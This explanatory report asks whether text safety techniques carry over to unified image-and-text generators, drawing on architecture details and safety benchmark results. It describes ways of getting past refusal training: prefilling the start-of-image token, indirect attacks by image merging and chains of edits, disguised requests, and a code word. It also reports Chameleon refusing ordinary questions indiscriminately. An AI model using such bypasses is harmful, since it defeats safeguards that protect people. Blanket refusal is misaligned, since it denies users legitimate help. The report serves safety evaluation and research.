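# Do safety techniques from language models transfer to unified multimodal generators?

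## How unified image generators and text safety techniques work

A unified multimodal model is a single AI model that can both interpret and produce text and images, and sometimes video. For example, a user can ask it what is happening in a photograph, then ask it to draw something new. Most unified models are built from an existing language model, which writes by predicting one piece of text after another. Researchers call this language model the backbone. Earlier image generators were mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains, using text only to guide the process.

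Developers limit harmful output from language models by training them to decline some requests, adjusting the signals inside them while they run, and trying to delete dangerous knowledge from their weights. If a unified model draws a picture in much the same way as it writes a sentence, these techniques might carry over to pictures with little extra work. How likely this is depends on how a picture becomes something a language model can predict, and on when the model could decline to draw it.

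### From pixels to tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Images have no such vocabulary, so developers build one by training an image tokenizer, a separate network with an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder compresses each small region of the image into a short list of numbers, called a vector. The codebook is a numbered list of reference vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each region's vector with the index of the nearest reference vector. This index is the image token. The decoder converts a grid of these tokens into pixels.

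Suppose a codebook has four entries and describes each region by just two numbers, brightness and roughness.

| Code | Brightness, roughness | Looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | 0.1, 0.1 | night sky |
| v1 | 0.9, 0.1 | pale sky |
| v2 | 0.2, 0.8 | dark foliage |
| v3 | 0.8, 0.9 | sunlit gravel |

Now take a picture with four regions: sky across the top, trees at the lower left, a gravel path at the lower right. The encoder turns the upper left region into (0.85, 0.15). That point lies about 0.07 from v1 and at least 0.75 from everything else, so the region becomes v1. The upper right region, at (0.80, 0.05), also lands on v1. The trees at (0.25, 0.70) become v2 and the path at (0.65, 0.85) becomes v3. Reading left to right and top to bottom, the picture is now v1, v1, v2, v3. The two patches of sky differed slightly in the original and no longer do. (In a real tokenizer the numbers have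 no such tidy meanings, because training sets them.)

Real codebooks are far larger. The tokenizer in *Emu3* (2024), a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has 32,768 codes and turns a 512×512 picture into 4,096 tokens, one for each block of 8×8 pixels. Four frames of video at that size also become 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses time as well as space. The tokenizer in *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is coarser. It has 16,384 codes and shrinks each side of a 384×384 picture by a factor of 16, which gives a 24×24 grid of 576 tokens.

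Emu3 represents a picture with codes from a list of 32,768. Each code carries 15 bits, so the encoded picture fits in 7,680 bytes, about a hundredth of what the raw pixels take. Compressing it this much loses some detail. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) identifies the tokenizer as the bottleneck of this approach, since richer codes make sequences very long and poorer ones discard detail before it reaches the main network.

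A developer can put a slur on a list of banned words, but a similar list of image codes wouldn't work because no single code is harmful. The same code may help draw a tree in one picture and hair or a wound in another, and the meaning appears only when the decoder combines many codes.

### One objective for words and pictures

Once a picture is a string of indexes, a model can learn to continue it as it learns to continue text. The rule is a chain of conditional probabilities:

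p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole sequence, words and image tokens together, and xₜ is the token at position t. Autoregressive generation means producing each token conditioned on the ones before it. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses exactly this formula to train the predecessor of Janus-Pro, and Emu3 uses the same loss for text, pictures and video.

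An Emu3 training example begins with a caption. A marker then opens the visual part, a line of plain text gives the resolution, and a second marker shows where the image tokens start. A closing marker follows the last image token. Other models use simpler layouts, but all of them need a signal, called the start-of-image token, to mark where the text ends and the image begins.

To continue the toy example, let the caption be "pale sky over trees and gravel", followed by the start-of-image token. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to v1 for the first region, 0.8 to v1 for the second, 0.5 to v2 for the third and 0.4 to v3 for the last. The probability of the whole picture, given the caption, is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.112, and the loss is −ln 0.112, or about 2.19. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The calculation would be the same if v2 stood for a word instead of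 foliage.

The two kinds of output still get somewhat different treatment. Emu3's developers halve the loss on visual tokens, because a picture contributes thousands of them and would otherwise swamp the text. Wu and colleagues count only the image tokens when the training example is a drawing task. They also sample pictures differently from prose. For each image token the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the system exaggerates the difference:

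l = l_u + s(l_c − l_u)

The terms l_c and l_u are a code's raw scores with and without the prompt, and the strength s is 5 by default. A code that scores 2 with the prompt and 1 without it ends up with a score of 6. This method is called classifier-free guidance. Ordinary chat does not use it, so even a model with one objective generates images somewhat differently from text.

### Four designs under one name

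Researchers apply the word "unified" to several different designs and disagree on how to classify them. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) sorts them into diffusion models, autoregressive models, and mixtures of the two. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) classifies BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, as diffusion-based, while *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classifies it as a mixture. For safety techniques, these labels matter less than whether the network that produces the words also produces the picture, and whether it produces the picture by picking entries from a list.

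For models that use discrete tokens throughout, the answer to both questions is yes. These include Emu3, Janus-Pro, Liquid and Meta's Chameleon. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes Liquid as a pretrained language model with visual tokens added to its vocabulary and a strictly shared backbone. Even in this group, some models have separate components. Chameleon uses one tokenizer both to read and to draw images. Wu and colleagues argue that these two jobs conflict, since reading requires high-level meaning and drawing requires local detail, so the Janus models use a separate encoder for each. They also predict words with the language model's original output layer and image codes with a new one that starts from random weights.

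Emu3 has a single vocabulary, but after pretraining its developers fine-tuned two separate versions, one to generate images and one to answer questions about images. Fine-tuning one version does not change the other, so a description of a model family as "aligned" may be true of only some of its versions.

Next-scale prediction is closely related to token-by-token prediction. VAR, the model that introduced it, draws a very coarse grid of codes first and then finer and finer ones. The product rule still applies, but each factor covers a whole grid rₛ instead of one token: p(x) = ∏ₛ p(rₛ | r₁, …, rₛ₋₁). A technique that works on a next-scale model may therefore not work on one that draws token by token. For this reason, Shakibania and colleagues judge that an early method for erasing concepts from next-scale models can't be applied to most generators with a shared text-and-image backbone.

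*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, which combines text tokens and diffusion in one network. BAGEL predicts text one token at a time but generates pictures by rectified flow, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns which way to move a noisy picture to make it cleaner. The pieces of the picture, which the paper also calls tokens, are continuous numbers and don't come from a codebook. BAGEL has two full sets of weights, one for text and the pictures it reads, and the other for the picture it is generating. The two sets interact in the attention layers, where each position draws information from the others.

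Deng and colleagues chose that arrangement after comparing three variants on a backbone of 1.5 billion parameters. Separate weights gave the lowest loss, most clearly on image generation, which they think suggests that the two objectives move a network's weights in different directions. If so, safety training that updates only BAGEL's text weights would leave its image-generation weights unchanged, and could affect the image only through the information those weights receive through attention. Show-o2 belongs in the same broad group. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, describe it as combining autoregressive modelling with diffusion denoising.

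In Qwen-Image and BLIP3-o, a language model guides a separate diffusion decoder. In Qwen-Image, a vision-language model (one that reads pictures and text) processes the request, a small adapter converts its internal activations, and a diffusion network generates the image from the result. The signals passed from the text side to the image side form the conditioning pathway. Wu and colleagues do not count a language model with an external diffusion model as truly unified, because the language model itself cannot generate images. *Argus-Unified* (2026) calls such systems loosely coupled, with separate token spaces. Deng and colleagues also object that the adapter often compresses the language model's output into a small number of vectors, which loses information.

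| Design | Examples | How the picture comes out | Same token framework as text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete tokens throughout | Chameleon, Emu3, Liquid, Janus-Pro | One code at a time | Yes, though Janus-Pro has a separate output layer for pictures |
| Next-scale prediction | VAR | One grid of codes at a time, coarse to fine | In part |
| Text tokens and diffusion in a shared network | BAGEL, Show-o2 | Noise removal inside the network | No |
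| Language model with a separate decoder | Qwen-Image, BLIP3-o | Noise removal in a second network | No |

Strictly speaking, only the first row shares a token framework with text. The best-known commercial systems may belong there too, but Deng and colleagues note that the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 remain undisclosed. Results on open models therefore apply to OpenAI's or Google's products only if the designs match.

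### The three techniques

Refusal training is fine-tuning on chosen replies. The developer collects requests, writes the reply that the model ought to give, and minimises the familiar loss on that reply alone:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The reply y is a polite refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. The helpful answers matter because a model trained only on refusals soon refuses everything. Preference training, a common variant, replaces the single correct reply with a pair of replies, one better and one worse.

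A steering vector changes behaviour without any training. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, for instance harmful requests H and harmless requests B, and records the activations h, the numbers that pass through the network at some layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean of h over H − mean of h over B

At run time, the researcher adds a multiple of v to h, giving h′ = h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour that distinguishes H, and a negative α pushes it away. When that behaviour is refusal, v is called a refusal direction.

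*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that earlier work found such a direction in text models at the last token of the request, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. The paper then measured the signal along this direction in five vision-language models while adding a blank image to each request. In three of them, the signal rose or fell as refusals did, but in the other two, refusals changed and the signal did not. So the direction captures part of what makes a model refuse, and how much it captures varies by model, even when the model isn't asked to generate an image.

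Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or abilities from the weights. Most versions combine two terms:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget term penalises the model for still producing the unwanted material. The retain term is the ordinary loss on everything worth keeping, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the retain term, the easiest way for training to remove the material is to break the model. Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Shakibania and colleagues mention RMU, a method for text models that maps the activations linked to a dangerous subject to random noise, and ELM, which trains a copy of the model to make harmful text less likely. Knowledge editing is a related but narrower technique that swaps one stated fact for another. In image generators, forgetting is usually called concept erasure, and it aims to stop the model from drawing a certain object, style or kind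 of content. There is a mature literature on concept erasure for diffusion models, with its own training objectives, but very little for token-based generators.

### Why a refusal has to be written

A picture cannot decline. A model might return a blank canvas or something harmless in place of what the user wanted, but to refuse it has to write words where it could have emitted the start-of-image token. A short formula makes the choice visible. Leaving aside any introductory phrase, the probability that a request r yields a picture x with tokens x₁ to x_N is

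p(x | r) = p(start-of-image | r) × ∏ₖ p(xₖ | r, start-of-image, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The first factor is the probability that the model starts an image, and the remaining factors are the probabilities of the image's tokens. In the earlier toy example, the picture's tokens had a joint probability of 0.112. If the picture shows something the developer wants to prevent, refusal training can make it less likely to appear. Before training, the model opens its reply with the start-of-image token 97 per cent of the time, so the picture's probability is about 0.109. After training, the model usually begins with "I cannot" and opens with the start-of-image token only 5 per cent of the time. The picture's probability falls to 0.0056, entirely because of the change in the first factor.

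Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, trained Janus-Pro to refuse requests for harmful images, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for harmful content. Their training set had 110 requests for feet and 110 harmless requests. The model was trained to answer requests for feet with "I cannot generate images of harmful content" and an end marker, and to answer harmless requests with a friendly phrase followed by the start-of-image token. Any reply containing that token counted as compliance. On average over three training runs, the models refused 89 per cent of plain requests for feet, and they complied with every harmless request.

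But people do not normally make pictures with Janus-Pro this way. Its standard image mode supplies the start-of-image token in advance, so the first factor is 1 regardless of refusal training, and the toy picture's probability returns to 0.112. Aerni and colleagues tried this mode on their trained models, which still drew recognisable feet. Janus-Pro also cannot produce words once image generation starts, because its output layer for pictures covers only image codes.

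Other designs rule out refusal in other ways. Harmon, a small open model that fills in masked parts of a picture over several rounds, has an image mechanism that always outputs a picture, so Aerni and colleagues left it out of the refusal experiment. In designs with a separate decoder, the language model may never write a reply, because the decoder draws the picture from the model's activations. Peng and colleagues recorded no refusals when they asked open unified models for unsafe pictures, and they attributed the result to this kind of structure. A refusal rate of zero in such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the backbone has learned, because the backbone had no opportunity to refuse.

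Some unified models can refuse a request in text and still produce an image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, studied requests for impossible edits, such as drying out the third pond in a picture that has only one. They define a proper refusal as text stating that the request cannot be met, with no image following it. They had to relax the no-image condition because the interfaces of some models produce an image even after the text has declined.

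The same study suggests that the obstacle lies more in the interface and the training than in diffusion itself. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BAGEL on about 38,000 pairs of feasible and infeasible requests. The model learned to reason in text and then draw when a request was feasible, and to explain the problem, write a fixed marker and stop when it was not. Refusals of impossible edits rose from 0.4 to 93.0 per cent, while wrong refusals of possible ones rose only from 0.0 to 0.8 per cent, and the quality of the edits improved slightly. None of the requests was harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety. They do show that a model without image codes can learn when to withhold a picture, provided that it writes the text first and the system acts on that text.

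Some commercial generators appear able to reply with text instead of an image. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, and that the interactive version answered prompts about race and religion with text. Outsiders cannot tell whether the image model itself declined these requests or a separate filter blocked them.

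Refusal training works mainly on the first factor of the formula. Concept erasure targets the later factors by trying to make the harmful picture unlikely even after drawing has begun, so it is designed to withstand a prefilled start-of-image token. A steering vector could act on the first factor or the later ones, depending on whether the researcher applies it at the end of the request or during drawing.

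### Three meanings of transfer

"Does it transfer?" can be three separate questions about the same technique, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

Transfer of the method means that a technique works when developers apply it afresh to image generation, using new image data. Emu3's developers did this with direct preference optimisation, a preference-training method widely used for language models. They had the model generate eight to ten pictures per prompt, asked three people to judge each set for visual appeal and fit to the prompt, and trained on the best and the worst. Human raters preferred the result, although several automatic scores fell slightly. The training aimed to make pictures more appealing rather than safer, but the method ran on image tokens without special adaptation. This is the least surprising kind of transfer for the designs in the first row of the table.

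Transferring the behaviour is a more demanding goal, because the developer trains the model on text alone and hopes that its picture output becomes safe as a side effect. The experiment with feet tested this, and the result depended on whether the model was free to choose its reply. When it was, its written refusals prevented most of the pictures, but it could still draw feet if the start-of-image token was already in place. The study covers one model and one stand-in concept, and refusal rates varied a good deal between training runs, so the contrast between the two modes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

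Transfer of the component means taking something built from text, such as a steering vector, and using it unchanged in an image generator. The blank-image experiment comes close to this. Researchers measured how the refusal signal relates to refusals on text-only requests, then applied that relation to requests with an image attached. The relation held in some models and failed in others. However, those models take images as input and cannot generate them, and the researchers measured the signal without altering it. A full test would compute a refusal direction from written refusals, add it while a unified model predicts image tokens, and examine the resulting images.

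## Benchmark comparisons of safety in text and image output

Benchmarks are the most direct test of whether safe behaviour transfers. Researchers send finished models harmful requests, some for text and some for images, and count how often the output is harmful. They do not retrain or alter the models, so they can test a dozen or more at once. However, unified models usually differ in backbone, training data, size and design together, which makes it hard to say why one scores worse than another.

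### How Uni-SafeBench scores an answer

Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench to find out whether a model becomes less safe when its developers add image generation. The benchmark contains 2,939 harmful requests in seven tasks. In four of the tasks, the model answers a question about a picture, and the harm can lie in the picture, the question, both, or only their combination. The other three tasks are writing something harmful (630 requests), drawing something harmful (390) and editing an innocent picture into a harmful one (229). They tested 16 models, including plain language models, vision-language models and unified models. Only BAGEL, Google's Gemini 2.5 and the open unified model Tar-7B could attempt every task.

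A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores the answers. It first summarises what the user wanted, then makes two judgments. For contextual safety, it compares the answer with that summary and labels it safe, unsafe or a refusal. For intrinsic safety, it judges the answer alone. An instruction to disconnect a red wire passes the intrinsic judgment but fails the contextual one if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment. A gory picture fails the intrinsic judgment even if the request was innocent. An answer counts as safe only if it passes both judgments.

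Three expert annotators labelled the same answers, and the automatic judge matched them 94.4 per cent of the time on contextual safety and 93.7 per cent on intrinsic safety. It matched them less often on the intrinsic safety of edited pictures, at 79.9 per cent, because a subtle edit may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the user asked for.

In a second check, Peng and colleagues repeated the scoring with a judge about thirty times larger. The two judges gave similar results for harmful text, with the original rating 46.3 per cent of BAGEL's answers unsafe in context and the larger one 49.0 per cent. For pictures drawn from text, BAGEL's unsafe share rose from 20.7 per cent with the original judge to 39.9 per cent with the larger one, and the rates for Gemini, Janus-Pro and Tar-7B also roughly doubled. These figures suggest that the original scores overestimate safety for pictures,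 although Peng and colleagues conclude that the original scores are unlikely to overestimate safety. The larger judge is not necessarily right, because the smaller one's ratings matched human ratings for 92.3 per cent of the pictures, but the gap between the judges makes the picture scores much less certain than the text scores.

*FlexUMM* (2026), which describes a way to vary how much computation a unified model uses, reports a rerun of the benchmark in which BAGEL was safe on 44.0 per cent of all requests. Peng and colleagues had measured 53.1 per cent. If two runs of the same model can differ by nine points, smaller gaps between models may be mostly noise.

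### What happens to safety in text

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, gave safe text replies to 98.1 per cent of the 630 harmful text requests. Three unified models that use it as their backbone scored lower, with Show-o2 at 89.4 per cent, Tar-7B at 66.0 and BAGEL at 51.4. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 96.5 per cent, against 87.6 for Tar-1.5B and 79.7 for Harmon, which are built on it.

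Something in how these models were built therefore weakened the safety their backbones had. It is harder to say whether training them to generate images was the cause, because the size of the loss varies so much. Tar-7B lost 32 points, while the smaller Tar model lost only 9. Show-o2 also lost about 9, although it refused outright more often than its backbone did (51.9 per cent of requests against 27.3).

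Peng and colleagues use "unification" for the whole process of turning a language model into a unified one, which changes the architecture, the training data, the objective and the weights. They do not attribute the loss of safety to any single part of it, and they add that current unified models generally get no safety training afterwards. A useful control would be the same backbone fine-tuned for just as long on harmless text alone. Earlier work they cite found that fine-tuning a language model to read pictures can already undo its safety training. This loss is avoidable, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that reads pictures, scored 98.7 per cent.

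To see where the loss begins, Peng and colleagues recorded the probabilities that three models assigned to possible first tokens of their replies to the 630 text requests. Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Refusal mass is the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal. Refusal margin is positive when those tokens are more probable than the alternatives.

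| Model | Entropy | Probability of the top token | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.0000178 | −11.9 |

The backbone almost always begins its response with a refusal, but BAGEL does so about once in 56,000 tries. This also affects image generation, because the first token is where the model can either begin a written refusal or produce the start-of-image token. A model that no longer begins with a refusal in conversation has little refusal behavior to carry over to image requests.

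However, the probe is only a proxy for safety. BAGEL was still safe on about half of these requests, so it must often have given harmless answers without opening with a refusal. Qwen2.5 assigned 94 per cent of the probability to refusal-like openings, but the judge counted only 27.3 per cent of its answers as explicit refusals. Fine-tuning can also change how a model usually begins its replies without changing what it will say later. Because the probe compares the same finished models, it cannot show which part of their training caused the shift.

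### Whether there was safety to lose

Janus-Pro responded safely to 63.5 per cent of the harmful text requests. Peng and colleagues compare this with 97.8 per cent for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a vision-language model from the same company, and take the gap as further evidence of reduced safety.

But Janus-Pro's backbone was DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, which had no safety training. A fairer comparison is DeepSeek-VL-Base, a vision-language model built from the same base model, also without safety training. It scored 64.8 per cent, almost the same as Janus-Pro. The detailed results were also close: 34.0 per cent of Janus-Pro's answers were unsafe in context, against 34.1 per cent for DeepSeek-VL-Base, and Janus-Pro refused 39.8 per cent of requests, against 40.3 per cent. DeepSeek-VL-Base is not an earlier version of Janus-Pro, so this isn't a true before-and-after test. Even so, the gap between Janus-Pro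 and the chat model probably reflects safety training that Janus-Pro never had.

By contrast, Chameleon, which Meta tuned for safety, responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the harmful text requests, the highest score of all 16 models. A model can therefore share a token framework between words and pictures and still produce very safe text. Chameleon explicitly refused 45.6 per cent of the harmful text requests, but at least 93 per cent of the requests in each of the four tasks with questions about pictures. It also had the lowest score on a test of ordinary questions about pictures, which Peng and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate refusal. Its image generator was unavailable, so these results do not measure the safety of its image output.

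### Safe text does not predict safe pictures

The open unified models refused none of the harmful text-to-image requests, but in image mode they often cannot refuse. The judge's instructions for pictures also allow only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so a picture could never count as a refusal.

Even without refusals, these models were safe on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests. For seven of them, the table lists this safety score alongside the one for text and a separate score for how well the model draws complicated but harmless prompts.

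| Model | Safe text replies | Safe pictures | Prompt-following score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JanusFlow | 16.2% | 76.2% | 0.318 |
| Harmon | 79.7% | 72.3% | 0.346 |
| Emu3 | 17.3% | 70.8% | 0.346 |
| Tar-1.5B | 87.6% | 68.7% | 0.364 |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 66.2% | 0.358 |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | 65.9% | 0.392 |
| BAGEL | 51.4% | 63.6% | 0.375 |

Models with safer text did not consistently produce safer images, as the first two columns show. JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro, had the least safe text and the safest images, while Show-o2 had the safest text and the second least safe images.

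The picture safety scores correlate much more closely with drawing ability. Across these seven models, the correlation between picture safety and prompt-following is about −0.9, so models that follow prompts better tend to draw more harmful pictures. The safety scores span only 13 points and depend heavily on the judge, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. But the overall pattern is what one would expect if the "safe" pictures were mostly failed attempts to draw what the prompt asked for.

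### One harmful target, several routes

Uni-SafeBench took its picture requests and its text requests from different existing datasets. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to make tasks more comparable by choosing the harmful result first and then writing requests that lead to it. They start with a short phrase for the harm, such as "knife attack", and have a language model expand it into a full scene. From the scene they write a direct prompt, a request to edit a harmless photograph, a request to merge two harmless pictures, and a series of four requests that reaches the scene step by step. Requests for harmful text are typed, printed in a picture, or split between a picture and a question.

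The benchmark has 6,802 cases and covers 15 models. Each of its 781 picture targets appears in four tasks, and each of its 1,226 text targets appears in three (781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3 = 6,802). Comparisons between two ways of asking for a picture therefore use the same targets, but comparisons between pictures and text do not. Some harms are tested in only one type of output, such as cyberattacks and financial scams in text and misuse of copyrighted characters in pictures.

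Lee and colleagues average the scores that three AI judges give each output. The averages correlate with human ratings at 0.96 over 20 combinations of model and task. This supports the ranking more than the exact rates, which vary by judge. On text-to-image requests, BAGEL's attack success rate is 55.4 per cent according to one judge and 79.8 per cent according to another.

| Model | Attack success, text to image | Attack success, text to text |
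| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6% | 47.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly every model did worse on safety in image output than in text output. GPT-5's gap is probably too large to be explained by different targets alone. Gemini's gap is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues used one Gemini model for images and another for text. OpenAI's and Google's systems also block some requests outside the model, while the open models showed no sign of working filters.

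In matched comparisons, some indirect attacks on commercial systems succeeded more often than direct prompts. GPT-5's attack success rate rose from 26.4 per cent for a direct prompt to 34.8 per cent when the harm came from merging two harmless images. Gemini's rose from 44.0 to 53.9 per cent over a series of edits. Open models were generally most vulnerable to direct prompts.

BLIP3-o is close to a natural experiment because its developers froze Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and trained only the diffusion network that turns its activations into images. Its text should therefore be about as safe as Qwen2.5-VL's, and the attack success rates are indeed similar, at 47.7 and 48.7 per cent. Adding an image generator to a language model need not make its text less safe if the language model's weights stay frozen. But freezing them did not make the images safe, since 61.6 per cent of the text-to-image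 attacks succeeded.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about BAGEL

On Uni-SafeBench, BAGEL's image output appears safer (63.6 per cent safe) than its text output (51.4 per cent). But in Lee and colleagues' results, attacks on BAGEL succeeded more often for image output (66.8 per cent) than for text (54.5 per cent).

The two benchmarks give similar results for the model's text, with harm in 46.3 and 54.5 per cent of answers, but very different results for its pictures, at 20.7 and 66.8 per cent. The choice of judge explains part of this difference. With the larger judge, Uni-SafeBench's figure for pictures rises from 20.7 to 39.9 per cent, and the gap between text and pictures shrinks from 26 points to 9. Text still has the higher rate of harm, whereas pictures have the higher rate under all three judges that Lee and colleagues used.

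Differences in the requests probably explain much of the rest. Uni-SafeBench took its picture prompts from an older dataset for image generators, and one printed example is a jumble of tags and misspelled sexual terms that a model might not turn into anything recognisable. Lee and colleagues wrote theirs as detailed, plausible scenes with one harmful element, which are easier to draw. The mix of subjects could also change which kind of output looks worse. On Uni-SafeBench, BAGEL was safe on 63 per cent of pictures about illegal activities, but on only 7 per cent of written answers to harmful questions about them. For self-harm, the written answers were safe more often, at 57 per cent compared with 20 per cent for pictures. These figures come from small samples of 21 to 60 requests.

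The safety gap between BAGEL and models with safety training also depends on how the text requests are worded. Uni-SafeBench's text requests are blatant, while Lee and colleagues disguise theirs as ordinary jobs, such as translating a sentence or summarising a technical process. Qwen2.5-VL was safe on 98.7 per cent of the blatant requests, but 48.7 per cent of the disguised ones succeeded against it. BAGEL was 47 points less safe than Qwen2.5-VL on the blatant requests and only 6 points less safe on the disguised ones. BAGEL therefore mainly lacks the tendency to refuse obviously harmful requests. The gap is smaller on disguised requests because Qwen2.5-VL had less protection against them to begin with.

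### Whether better understanding makes a generator less safe

A model has to understand a harmful request before it can draw what the request describes. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes unified models more dangerous than diffusion models. They compared five unified models with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 1,184 prompts, many of them from the message board 4chan and a gallery of AI images. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt with external filters switched off. An OpenAI classifier labelled the resulting 82,880 pictures and agreed with human labels on 89.2 per cent of a sample of 400.

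The unified models generally produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, an average of 28 and 20 per cent of the images from the two diffusion models were unsafe, while the unified models ranged from 30 per cent (TokenFlow) to 61 per cent (Janus-Pro).

Many of the diffusion models' pictures were safe only because they were broken. Leng and colleagues took 50 complicated 4chan prompts and counted the pictures that showed garbled shapes or merely spelled out the prompt's words. The diffusion models produced such pictures 80 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for any unified model. The classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of the broken pictures safe. The researchers replaced rude words in the prompts with harmless ones to check whether they were causing the failures, but the rates hardly changed (75.5 and 66.5 per cent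 for the diffusion models). They conclude that unified models look less safe because they understand more, not because they are worse aligned.

A test in Chinese supports this. When Leng and colleagues translated the long prompts, the diffusion models' unsafe rate fell to zero because they could not follow the language and drew something unrelated or broken. Janus-Pro's rate fell from 61 to 20 per cent, though it still understood enough to draw some of what the prompts described. The rates fell because the models understood the requests less well, not because anyone had made them safer.

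The contrast between the two families is less clear with a second classifier than in the main results. The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that this classifier agreed with humans 73.5 per cent of the time. It rated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large unsafe on 38.3 per cent of the long prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for Janus. Another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, was rated unsafe on 49.0 per cent of a set of shorter prompts, a higher rate than Janus or TokenFlow. Diffusion models can evidently produce harmful images when they follow the prompt.

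In the supplement, Leng and colleagues also tested their suspicion that the language side of a unified model might add harmful detail to a prompt before the model draws it. They asked three models to rephrase the long prompts in text. Contrary to the suspicion, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for BAGEL, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro toned down the wording the most, but it also had the highest unsafe rate when it drew from the original prompts. Although the rephrasing was separate from image generation, the results fit the idea that caution in text does not by itself carry over to images.

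Lee and colleagues also argue that stronger models are less safe, but their evidence is thin. It covers only four models, so one unusual model can decide the result. They report a correlation of 0.53 between drawing ability and harmful pictures, and of 0.96 between general knowledge and harmful text. Their published scores for these models instead give about −0.28 for pictures and 0.90 for text. The picture correlation comes close to 0.53 only if it includes text-to-image requests and excludes editing.

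Their other example is Show-o and its successor, Show-o2. Attack success rose from 15.5 per cent in Show-o to 54.1 per cent in Show-o2 for text, but only from 60.6 to 65.8 per cent for images. Show-o2 is more capable, but it also uses Qwen2.5 instead of Phi-1.5 as its backbone, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this change explains part of the increase.

### Lost, never given, or out of reach

A model may produce few harmful pictures because it refuses harmful requests or because it draws badly. Suppose one model refuses 75 per cent of harmful requests and manages to draw 80 per cent of the rest, while a second never refuses but manages to draw only 20 per cent of all requests. Both produce harmful pictures for 20 per cent of harmful requests, but the second will become more dangerous as soon as its developers improve its drawing.

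The severity ratings from Lee and colleagues help to distinguish refusal from inability, because a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1. When the harmful request was printed inside a picture, Show-o had an attack success rate of zero and an average rating of 1.00, so it refused nothing and most likely could not read the words. GPT-5 had a slightly higher attack success rate of 5.5 per cent, but its average rating of 0.42 means that it refused more than half of the requests. Inability may also explain why open models seemed safer than commercial ones at merging pictures, with an average attack success rate of 27.6 per cent compared with 39.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often misunderstood the instructions and drew something arbitrary.

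The scores often do not show whether safety techniques have transferred. BAGEL responded safely to 90 per cent of the Uni-SafeBench prompts that threatened the privacy of public figures, but Peng and colleagues point out that this could reflect either alignment or an inability to draw a recognisable person.

Lee and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own outputs were unsafe, to see if they could recognise harm they had failed to prevent. Most leading models' answers matched those of the external judges about 60 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models recognise harm, since a model that called all of BAGEL's text-to-image outputs unsafe would match the judges about two-thirds of the time.

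To tell whether unification removed a model's alignment or the model never had any, researchers need a measurement from before unification. For text, they can get one when the backbone is available to test, as Qwen2.5 is for BAGEL. For images, there is usually no such baseline, because the backbone could not generate images and so never learned when to refuse to. A zero refusal rate for images therefore cannot show that unification removed any alignment. Text refusals may not have extended to images, the backbone may have had no refusals to extend, or the image mode may have given the model no way to refuse. To find out which, researchers have to train a model to refuse in text and then test what images it generates.

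## Experiments on refusal and preference training

Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of safety training by choosing the training examples and then testing the resulting model. In the most direct experiment of this kind so far, Aerni and colleagues taught Janus-Pro to refuse requests for feet. They also asked the trained models for feet using a name that never appeared in the refusal training.

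### A code word for feet

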